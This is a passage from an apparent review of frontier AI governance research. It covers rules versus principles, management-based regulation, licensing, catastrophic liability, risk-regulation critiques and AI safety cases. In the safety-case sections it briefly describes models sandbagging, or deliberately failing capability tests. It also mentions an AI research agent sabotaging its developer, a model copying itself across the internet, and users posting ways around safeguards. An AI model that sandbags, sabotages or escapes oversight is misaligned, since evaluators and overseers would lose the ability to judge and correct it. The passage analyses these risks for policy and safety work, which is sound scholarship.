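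Hatz accepts most of this but thinks it leaves out how researchers use the comparison. They may borrow concepts, such as deterrence, and then describe exactly where AI departs from them. They may also use the comparison to revive ambitious ideas. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear technology to an international body under the Baruch Plan, so a proposal to do the same with AI would have a precedent. Or they may use the comparison as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan that froze one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same reaction. These uses don't require the two technologies to be alike in every respect.

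This is a good defence of careful history, but it applies to fewer cases than it appears to. A proposal for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency depends on AI being similar to nuclear technology, because the agency's inspectors would need something to inspect. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI, so the review was unlikely to include a researcher who studied nuclear history and concluded that it had no lessons for AI.

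Some comparisons do not depend on AI resembling the other industry. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* points out that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. This raises the question of why a technology of comparable importance should be checked less, but the comparison does not establish what the checks should consist of.

The hardest difference to overcome is that nobody yet knows how to verify that a very capable model is safe. Engineers know how to test whether a wing will hold, so an aviation standard can require the test. A reader of Karnofsky's call pointed this out and asked for cases in which people had been equally unsure what safety required. Another reader, who was helping to write the European standards for AI, replied that if a standards committee's experts cannot agree on any method of showing that a product is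 safe, the committee can always write a standard that gives the product no way to comply. This is logically sound, but it assumes a committee willing to shut a valuable product out of the market and a government willing to support it.

The Apollo 11 entry is one of the few on Karnofsky's list that fit the first reader's request. In 1969 NASA quarantined its astronauts in case they had brought back living organisms from the moon, a danger that nobody had seen and few scientists expected. The quarantine was obviously incomplete, because the crew opened the capsule in the Pacific Ocean, where any organisms in the lunar dust could have escaped. Keeping the men sealed inside would have been more dangerous for them.

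### Whether any study changed a policy

Most of the studies have had no clear influence on policy. Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, took the form that Karnofsky had described a few months earlier. The Select Agent study came out three months after the framework, so it cannot have shaped it. Karnofsky's present job means that the case studies could have influenced a later version, but no public document shows that they did.

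Several of the workshop recommendations from Narayanan and colleagues were about how to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

California is the one clear case. In July 2025, a few weeks after the working group reported, state senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 and said the changes applied the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its opening section names the working group and endorses the group's principles.

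The group had advantages the other authors lacked, since the governor had asked for its advice and a senator already had a bill on the subject. Its report also contained much besides history, including evidence about current models, and the law's opening section does not mention tobacco or oil.

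## Legal and regulatory theory applied to frontier developers, 2023 to 2026

California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. The legislature could instead have required particular tests, licensed developers, or relied on lawsuits after an accident. Regulation scholars have compared these options in other industries for decades, and from 2023 law professors and AI governance institutes did the same for frontier developers.

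### One requirement written two ways

A rule specifies exactly what people must do, such as drive no faster than 70 miles per hour, while a principle sets a goal, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to work out how to meet it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) asked where requirements for frontier developers should fall between the two. They took much of the comparison from older scholarship, especially a 2018 report for the British government by the economist Christopher Decker.

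In an invented example, a government wants developers to find out whether a new model could help with cyberattacks.

- As a rule: before release, the developer must give the model the 50 hacking exercises on an official list, and must not release it if it completes more than 20.
- As a principle: before release, the developer must use adequate methods to find out whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks, and must reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

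In the developer's tests, the model completes 18 exercises without any tools. Customers will use it with software that lets it run commands and search the web, and with those tools it completes 31.

| | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The developer knows at once that 18 is a pass | The developer has to guess whether the regulator will accept the test |
| Flexibility | Officials must amend the list whenever models or tools change | The same wording covers new tools and new kinds of attack |
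| Evasion | The developer can pass by leaving out the tools | The developer can argue that a cheap test was "adequate" |
| Enforcement | An inspector compares two numbers | An inspector has to know how to test a model |

Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of gaming a rule. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test was running.

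"From Principles to Rules" recommends starting with principles for most requirements. Nobody has settled how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the best way to draw out what a model can do varies between models, so a detailed rule could soon be obsolete. The paper recommends keeping even voluntary standards fairly abstract for now. The main exception is reporting, where a specific rule makes sense because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. The paper expects other requirements to become more specific as good practice emerges.

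American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and shifting towards principles from the 1990s. The detailed rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many considered them too burdensome. An important difference, Schuett and colleagues point out, is that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

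The weak point of the recommendation is that AI regulators know less than the companies. A principle restrains a developer only if somebody can tell an adequate test from an inadequate one. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can design them. This is often true, but in the example the regulator still has to know enough to ask about the tools. Until it does, the developer is about as free as it would be without regulation. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to hire experts urgently, give them powers to investigate, and perhaps station them permanently in developers' offices, as American bank supervisors do at the largest banks.

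They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and admit that this could support either rules or principles. A company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. Their examples of principles-based regimes include British financial regulation, but in 2009, after the banking crisis, Hector Sants, the head of the Financial Services Authority, said that such an approach does not work with people who have no principles.

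### Leashes instead of guardrails

Schuett and colleagues count management-based regulation as a principles-based approach, though they note that scholars disagree about whether the labels mean the same thing. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes the two. Performance-based regulation, which the paper equates with principles, sets results that a firm must achieve, whereas management-based regulation requires a risk plan. In the hacking example, a management-based rule might require the developer to write a plan covering how the model could help attackers, how to test for this and how to act on the results, then to follow the plan and keep it up to date.

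Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania's law school has studied this form of regulation since at least 2003, when he published an article on it with the political scientist David Lazer. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Coglianese, 2024) recommended it for AI because the technology takes so many forms. Coglianese and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, developed the argument in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025).

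Coglianese and Crum argue that AI has too many uses for a regulator to set fixed rules, or "guardrails", for all of them, and that a fixed rule can miss its target even when the regulator knows the use. A ban on using race as a variable, for instance, would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it could prevent developers from checking whether their model discriminates. Coglianese and Crum instead propose regulation that works like a dog's leash, allowing exploration under supervision. A firm could try new uses of AI as long as its staff kept looking for risks and dealing with them.

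They accept some fixed rules. A regulator could require a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm, and could hold a car's AI-assisted brakes to the same test as any other brakes. But they think a management requirement will always be needed as well, to catch problems that no rule covers. Article 9 of the AI Act is one of their examples of a leash.

They suggest asking whether a person doing the same task would need regulation, in which case the AI probably does too. They would make requirements stricter for tools that could do more harm or have already misbehaved. These requirements might include more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the firm's plan. They also want outside auditors to keep the plans from becoming mere paperwork. In the case of the Uber crash in Arizona, they suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have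 asked for more testing at night.

Some of the evidence on management-based regulation in other sectors is encouraging. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. The economist Lori Bennear compared more than 31,000 factories and found that releases fell further where the planning laws applied, though the effect was measurable for only about six years. Coglianese and Crum cite her study, along with research by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett that found fewer illnesses after federal rules required juice makers to plan for food hazards.

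These results are only partly relevant to frontier AI. Factories release chemicals every year and contaminated juice makes people ill fairly often, so researchers can compare the figures before and after a law. But a planning law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could be useless for many years without anyone being able to tell from the number of catastrophes. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as how many flaws an auditor finds in developers' tests.

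The leash metaphor is also flawed because the developer holds the leash, and the developer's incentives are the reason for regulating in the first place. A leash is also no use if the dog is stronger than its owner. Coglianese and Crum consider an AI tool that resists control by both the firm and the regulator, but most of their examples are self-driving cars, social media and software that sorts people or pictures. Their case is strongest for harms that a firm can notice and correct in time.

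### Licences and the advantage of incumbents

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already proposed stricter rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models need their own rules because a model can have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly. For example, in February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted copies online.

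The proposal has three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards that involves developers, academics and consumer representatives. The second is giving regulators visibility into what developers are doing, through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make developers comply, which could begin with voluntary certificates and go on to a supervisory authority that publishes violations and imposes fines. The strictest option is a licence.

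A licence to deploy would work like drug approval, with the developer having to show that it met the safety standards before releasing a model widely. Anderljung and colleagues think this may not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use it internally. They also consider a licence to develop, which might require good security and a risk assessment before training starts. Their precedents are the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program. Other researchers studied the Select Agent Program for Karnofsky later that year.

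"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) supported licences only for activities that could cause large-scale harm, and only where weaker measures seemed inadequate. It did not propose licensing the models of 2023, and it warned that acting too early could lock in bad requirements.

The main objection to licensing is that it protects companies that already have licences. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. This would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $2 billion a year on its models, but 20% to those of a newcomer that spends $100 million. An established company may therefore welcome an expensive rule that burdens its rivals more. It can also help write the standards, since it has the experts the regulator needs.

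Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in a July 2023 essay, "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and in governments, and would shut out people who develop AI openly. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave critics some grounds for suspicion, because eight of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm among their affiliations.

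Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and say its designers should actively counteract this. They suggest subsidizing smaller developers, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and requiring a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. A subsidy would cover the $20 million cost. It would not help a newcomer whose application takes a year while its competitors keep releasing models, or one that wants to publish its model for anyone to download and cannot meet a standard written for companies that keep theirs secret.

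Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised a different difficulty in "An FDA for AI?" (2024). Approval works best when the regulator can define the product and test it for the harm in question. A frontier model is hard to define as a product because other companies adapt it and build on it, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of its worst effects. Carpenter and Ezell think governments could learn from lighter forms of regulation first, while the tests improve, without ruling out approval.

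A national licence would also leave developers free to move abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and might also refuse to export advanced chips to them. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak money-laundering controls. The CSET and CNAS workshops had studied these lists. The threat of losing trade could persuade a country to pass the required laws, but it would be harder to find out whether the laws worked, as with money laundering.

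### Making developers pay for catastrophes

Liability can make a company more careful before an accident, because it may have to pay damages afterwards. Under American negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a court may already look to voluntary AI standards when it decides what reasonable care involves. Following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about cargo lost at sea, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

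Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence law is too weak for frontier AI. An injured person may not be able to name a precaution the developer should have taken, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), he proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

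This still leaves harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for, including some so destructive that no court would remain to hear the case. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal it. Courts normally award such damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop this condition.

1. Releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion.
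2. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion. Their expected bill is therefore only $10 million, and the other $990 million of expected harm falls on everyone else.
3. A safeguard costs $50 million and would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million in expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs will not buy it.
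4. The same weakness in the model has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller accident, with damage of $20 million. To charge the developer for the missing $990 million, a court would add punitive damages of $990 million ÷ 1/20 = $19.8 billion if that accident happened.
5. If the safeguard also halves the chance of the smaller accident, it now saves the developer about $500 million, and the developer buys it.

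The last step of Weil's argument depends on the small accident and the catastrophe having a common cause. A cheaper fix that prevented only the small accident would save the developer almost as much money while leaving the catastrophe just as likely. Weil therefore wants the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them.

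One advantage of this approach is that the government does not have to choose the safeguards. The developer knows its model best and would look for the cheapest way to reduce what it expects to pay. Regulators who write rules or judge licence applications need much of that knowledge themselves.

But someone still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the award in the example depends heavily on that estimate. If the true figure is 1 in a million, the right award is $198 million instead of $19.8 billion. No accident record can show which is correct, and a jury would hear experts defend both. Regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how much risk to allow, but unlike a court, which orders a company to pay once, they can revise a requirement later.

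American constitutional law is another obstacle. The punitive award in the example is 990 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The Court has also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, but Weil's damages are meant to cover the risk to everybody.

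The scheme also depends on a warning accident that ends up in court. If the catastrophe comes first, no developer will have paid anything in advance. And a company that could owe $19.8 billion for a $20 million accident has a strong reason to hide the accident or settle quietly. Dobbe warned that blame has a similar effect inside organisations. Weil's proposal would probably work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents. Schuett and colleagues take no position on which enforcement measures are best, but they also expect a combination to be necessary.

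The law on nuclear accidents takes almost the opposite approach to Weil's. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues recognise that the cap does not limit the damage itself, but they think a similar bargain could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards in return for limited liability. This would give developers certainty and ensure that victims received some money quickly. It would also make the gap in the second step of the example permanent, so the safety standards would have to achieve what Weil wants liability to achieve.

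The proposed AI Liability Directive would have set common European rules on some of these questions, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### Kaminski's warning about risk regulation

Apart from Weil, the scholars discussed so far mostly accept that the law should treat AI as a source of risks to manage. Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado's law school examined that choice in "Regulating the Risks of AI" (2023). Lawmakers in the United States and Europe were adopting risk regulation, and Kaminski argued that it brings assumptions from the fields where it developed.

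Risk regulation works best on harms that people can count. A regulator can compare how often hiring software wrongly rejects men and women, for example. The indignity of losing a job to a decision that nobody will explain is much harder to quantify, so a risk assessment may omit it or mention it only briefly. Risk regulation also tends to focus on fixing a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes they should not use it at all. It can make a political choice look like a technical one. Deciding that a certain error rate is acceptable, for instance, partly means deciding who should bear the errors. Risk regulation also usually gives nothing to the people who are harmed, whereas a lawsuit can compensate them and reveal a harm that the regulator overlooked.

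Kaminski also distinguishes four kinds of risk regulation. One relies on calculation, such as comparing costs with benefits. Another uses assessments to inform the public and let it take part, as when American environmental law requires an agency to publish a project's likely effects. A third helps a regulator decide where to send its inspectors. The fourth is the risk management that companies do for themselves. A law that only requires someone to "assess the risks" could mean any of these, and they make companies answerable to very different people. The three lines model, which belongs to the fourth kind, keeps the board well informed but gives the public no role.

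In frontier AI, a preference for measurable harms can also work against people who worry mainly about catastrophes, since nobody has data on a disaster that has never happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), by three computer scientists, makes a similar point about demands for strong evidence before regulation. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. The paper also notes that developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but that subtler bias in how it describes them often survives. A regulator who looked only for harms that are easy to test for would miss both this subtler bias and an unprecedented disaster.

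Casper and colleagues say regulation should first aim to produce better evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so. But a regulator who agrees with these objections, and with Dobbe's objection to probabilities, must still decide how much risk to accept. The objections are better arguments for supplementing risk assessment with tools such as bans, public consultation and compensation than for abandoning it.

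### How much legal work had entered the field

*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review, shows how far the subject had grown since Dafoe's 2018 agenda. Maas sorted the research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could do something about it and how, and work that recommends particular policies. Dafoe had discussed domestic regulation mainly in connection with public opinion, but law appears in all three parts of Maas's review. The review covers the laws that already apply to AI, the powers of governments and standards bodies, advice on writing rules that will not go out of date, and proposals for licensing and new regulators.

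The review is weaker evidence that lawyers had joined the field. Maas deliberately included studies of other technologies and everyday AI by people who had no interest in advanced AI, if the work could help those who did. A law article on the list may show only that its subject was relevant. Maas estimated that the review captured at most about 70% of the work on many of the questions, partly because much of it was unpublished. Research describing the problem was also better organised than research drafting concrete proposals, where legal training would be most useful.

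Coglianese, Kaminski and Weil all wrote as members of law faculties. *From Principles to Rules* had five authors, who listed affiliations with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security, RAND and the University of Oxford. None listed a law faculty, though the paper's footnotes cite decades of legal scholarship. *Frontier AI Regulation* came mainly from institutes, universities and AI companies, with two authors from the law firm Akin Gump. Trager's team included José Jaime Villalobos of the Legal Priorities Project. In these works at least, the institutes wrote most about licences and requirements designed specifically for frontier models, while the law professors tended to start from an established legal tool and ask how well it suited AI.

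By 2026 some legal scholars were also asking what law could contribute to the design of the models themselves. In "Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI" (2026), Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, and his colleagues propose that developers could build AI systems to obey legal rules, borrow the methods judges use to interpret unclear instructions, and use legal concepts as templates for making AI systems trustworthy. Agency law, for example, has long dealt with people who act on someone else's behalf and may know more than the person they serve. An AI system that manages a customer's money is in a similar position, although a court cannot fine it or take away its licence.

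## Safety cases adapted for frontier AI, 2024 to 2025

When a law requires a developer to reduce risk to an acceptable level, somebody has to judge whether the developer has done so. In several British industries, the firm must argue in writing that it has. Engineers call this document a safety case. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the firm shows otherwise.

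### From nuclear plants to oil platforms

Britain formally introduced the safety case in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that their equipment was safe by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage firms to examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases emerged as the alternative.

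In one of those accidents, in July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. Railway operators came under a similar duty in 1994. The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires, and aviation and self-driving car companies also write them.

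Safety cases suit principles-based regulation, which sets goals and lets firms decide how to meet them. Suppose the goal is that the crew of an oil platform can survive a gas fire. One operator might build a thick wall between the gas equipment and the living quarters, while another might put the quarters on a separate platform joined by a bridge. The goal applies to both designs, whereas a rule about walls would be no use for the second. Each operator's safety case explains why its design meets the goal.

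An operator starts the safety case during design, when changes are cheap, and keeps revising it until the system is scrapped.

It is hard to say how many accidents safety cases have prevented. Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence on whether they are.

### Two ways to draw the argument

Safety cases can be very long, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations are goal structuring notation (GSN) and claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). The petrol depot, where an automatic switch and a worker with a gauge both guard against an overfilled tank, shows how the two notations differ.

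| In the depot's safety case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A fire that can kill the neighbours happens less than once in 100,000 years | Goal | Claim |
| Multiply the chances that the worker misses the mark, the switch fails and the petrol ignites | Strategy | Argument |
| The switch has passed 600 tests without a failure | Solution | Evidence |
| The staff fill the tank 100 times a year | Context | No separate symbol |
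| The gauge and the switch fail independently | Assumption | Side-claim attached to the argument |
| Why once in 100,000 years is rare enough | Justification | No separate symbol |

The test record supports the operator's figure of one failure in 200 attempts. A switch that failed that often would pass 600 tests in a row only about 5% of the time.

With either diagram, a reviewer can directly find the claim that the gauge and the switch fail independently, and ask how the operator knows. If the two share a power supply, the argument fails at that point. Safety engineers call a specific doubt like this a defeater, and a good safety case lists the known defeaters and answers each one.

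### Six steps for an AI developer

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system is safe. It covers only catastrophes, such as events that kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars of damage. The developer has to argue that the chance of causing one stays below a set figure, for instance 0.1%, during a fixed period of use. Clymer and colleagues modelled the procedure on methods that examine a system part by part, such as failure mode and effects analysis.

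1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, and where. OpenAI's system, for example, included millions of copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with particular outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that human thieves cannot get at the weights.
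4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one AI agent together with the filter that checks its output.
5. Argue that each part is unlikely to cause any of the outcomes by itself.
6. Argue the same about the parts acting together.

The sixth step matters because parts that look safe separately can fail in combination. For instance, one agent might write faulty code and another might approve it.

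For the fifth step, Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, which they call inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They expect developers to rely on them roughly in that order as models become more powerful. In 2024, developers relied mostly on inability arguments.

### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone put it online without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues compare such a model to a baby who will not steal a diamond because he cannot walk.

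Because it would be irresponsible to ask a model to help build a real biological weapon, the developer tests it with a proxy task, a safe task that the model should be able to do if it could do the dangerous one. A red team first works out how someone might misuse the model, perhaps by asking it for step-by-step instructions, and then picks the proxy. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about developing such weapons.

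The conclusion follows only if six things are true:

1. The red team has identified the ways in which people or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out any of them.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as the safety case applies.
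6. The red team is about as good at thinking of strategies as attackers and the model will be.

The extra training in the third condition is meant to reveal hidden ability. A model can fail a task because the tester worded the request badly, and a more advanced model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. So the red team does the tasks itself and trains the model on the results. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability, though the examples may have been too few, or the model might have been able to solve the task by a different method from the one they showed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have a limited understanding of when this kind of training works.

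The last two conditions concern what happens after release. Users will find better prompts and build software that lets the model plan and use tools, so a model that narrowly failed at a dangerous task in the laboratory may later succeed. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which the developer shows by testing the model on easier versions of the task and finding that it fails even on ones much easier than the real task.

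The second condition works in only one direction. A model that cannot answer basic questions about biological weapons will not be much help in making one, but a model that can answer them may still be harmless, since the answers are also in textbooks. The choice of proxy therefore involves a trade-off. An easy proxy gives strong reassurance when a model fails it, but models soon stop failing it. A harder proxy stays useful for longer, but failing it leaves a smaller safety margin.

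Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but weak in "scalability", meaning how well they apply to more powerful systems. They point out that a model that could do half of all paid mental work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

They also show that existing company policies contain unstated safety cases. Anthropic had promised to secure a model's weights if the model became able to survive and copy itself on the internet. They suggest that this promise rests on an argument that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors what the model does on company servers. Writing the argument down lets others dispute it, for example by pointing out that a model that cannot copy itself might still help a terrorist.

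Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that somebody disputes the safety case and the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. They took the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft.

### Four components and two places to use them

Buhl and colleagues, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published their paper in October 2024. It focuses more on what a safety case must contain and who would use it than on the arguments. They give four components and illustrate them with a sketch of a safety case for a model open to the public.

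| Component | Its job | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | State the conditions in which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model; the developer must write a new case if later improvements exceed a set allowance |
| Objectives | Define "safe enough" | The chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below 1 in 10 million a year |
| Arguments | Explain why the evidence is sufficient | The model lacks each of the abilities that could lead to such an event |
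| Evidence | Support each claim | Test results, expert opinion on where to set the limits, a report by an outside red team |

The depot's 600 tests supported a claim about a switch with a failure rate of 1 in 200. No set of capability tests comes close to supporting the sketch's objective of 1 in 10 million, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim their sketch would be sufficient. They expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives, or to set a limit on the model's capabilities instead of a limit on risk.

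A frontier safety framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. A developer could use the safety case to show that it has followed its framework, but Buhl and colleagues say it must also explain why following the framework makes the system safe. If the framework allows release below a certain test score, for example, the developer has to explain why a model scoring below that threshold could not do serious harm.

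Inside a company, one team would write the safety case, another would review it, and senior managers would use it to decide whether to go ahead. The company could also use it after release. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of somebody posting a new way around a model's safeguards on social media. The company's response team could check whether the safety case had allowed for this, and therefore whether the existing safeguards are enough.

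The mildest legal option is to require developers to send their safety cases to a regulator that has no power to block a release. The regulator would learn how the best-informed companies manage risk and could use this to write rules for everyone else. A stronger law would make approval of the safety case a condition of deployment, as British law does for nuclear plants. A court could also read a safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

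Safety cases have much the same strengths and weaknesses as principles do when compared with fixed rules. They may also be too secret or too technical for outsiders to check, and a regulator that relies on companies to explain good practice may never build its own expertise. Buhl and colleagues still think safety cases suit frontier AI, mainly because the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies build it. They suggest that regulators could switch from safety cases to precise rules for older kinds of model as the frontier moves on.

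They advise developers to start writing safety cases now, because doing so will improve the methods, but advise decision-makers not to rely on the cases yet. This is sensible but may be hard to follow. A manager under pressure to release a model may struggle to treat a long, carefully structured document as an experiment.

### From a real attack to a test score

A month later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) filled in one branch of such an argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Three of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The template's structure draws partly on a 2021 set of templates for autonomous vehicles. Their writers included Heidy Khlaaf, who later published the hazard analysis of Codex, and Robin Bloomfield,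 a safety engineer known for CAE and the newer method Assurance 2.0.

The template is an inability argument about cyberattacks. Using CAE, it breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until a test can support them.

1. **The whole system.** The model poses no unacceptable risk if the developer deploys it.
2. **One kind of harm.** It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Other safety cases would have to cover biological weapons, loss of control and so on.
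3. **One kind of attack.** It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so for those the developer relies on monitoring and a plan to take the model offline.
4. **One risk model.** It cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid.
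5. **The proxy task.** It cannot bring a non-expert up to an apprentice's score on two sets of practice exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them.
6. **The set-up.** This holds for each relevant way of testing, such as people chatting with the model or the model working as an agent.
7. **The result.** In a given set-up, the score was below the apprentice's.

Between the fourth and fifth claims, the safety case switches from real attacks to exercises that stand in for them. These exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a tester hides a string of characters on a target computer and the player has to break in to read it. They are easy to score because the player either gets the string or does not. The developer measures only performance on these exercises, even though a government's concerns all lie in the first four claims.

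In a hypothetical test of 40 exercises, non-experts solve 4 with a search engine and 8 with a search engine and the model, while apprentices solve 15 with only a search engine. The model passes because the non-experts using it still score below the apprentices. Under the template, this counts as no uplift, even though the model doubled the number of exercises the non-experts solved. Many slightly better attackers could still do a lot of damage. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and say that future work should cover the number of attacks as well as their sophistication.

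Capture-the-flag exercises can also be easier than real attacks, because players know that there is a weakness to find and no security team is watching. But the exercises can understate what a criminal could do, because a criminal can spend months on one target, while a volunteer in a study has limited time and little motivation. The template therefore requires separate evidence, from experts or from experiments with people of known ability, that the exercises resemble the real work and that the scores match real levels of skill.

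Other claims concern whether the testers got the model to perform at its best. They should try many prompts, give it tools, train it on similar tasks and continue until further effort brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, but included the possibility.

Throughout, the template lists defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might fail. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose exercises that the model does badly on. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may never have considered them. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers. If the monitoring revealed a new kind of attack, the company would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues propose remedies for some of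 these defeaters, such as setting the pass mark low enough to leave room for error, and leave others to be addressed in a full safety case.

Each claim in the template is either true or false, which makes the whole argument look firmer than it is. If the conclusion depends on eight claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all eight hold is about 66%, assuming the doubts are unrelated. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future work. They chose not to put a number on the top claim because it would imply a precision that nobody can yet achieve. Two of them, Marie Buhl and Jonas Schuett, had also worked on the October sketch, which set a limit of 1 in 10 million.

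### The UK institute's programme and its open questions

The template was part of a research programme on safety cases that the British institute, or AISI, had announced earlier in 2024. The programme concerned models more advanced than any that existed and focused on loss of human control. AISI considered arguments from capability tests sufficient for existing models. It was already working with the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, one other organisation and two frontier developers.

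Full safety cases for such models were impossible, so the institute planned "sketches" based on guesses about the results of experiments that nobody had done. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. The developer trains the agent by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, in the hope that this rewards honesty. The sketch sets out the conditions for this to work, including that an agent good at debating is also mostly honest.

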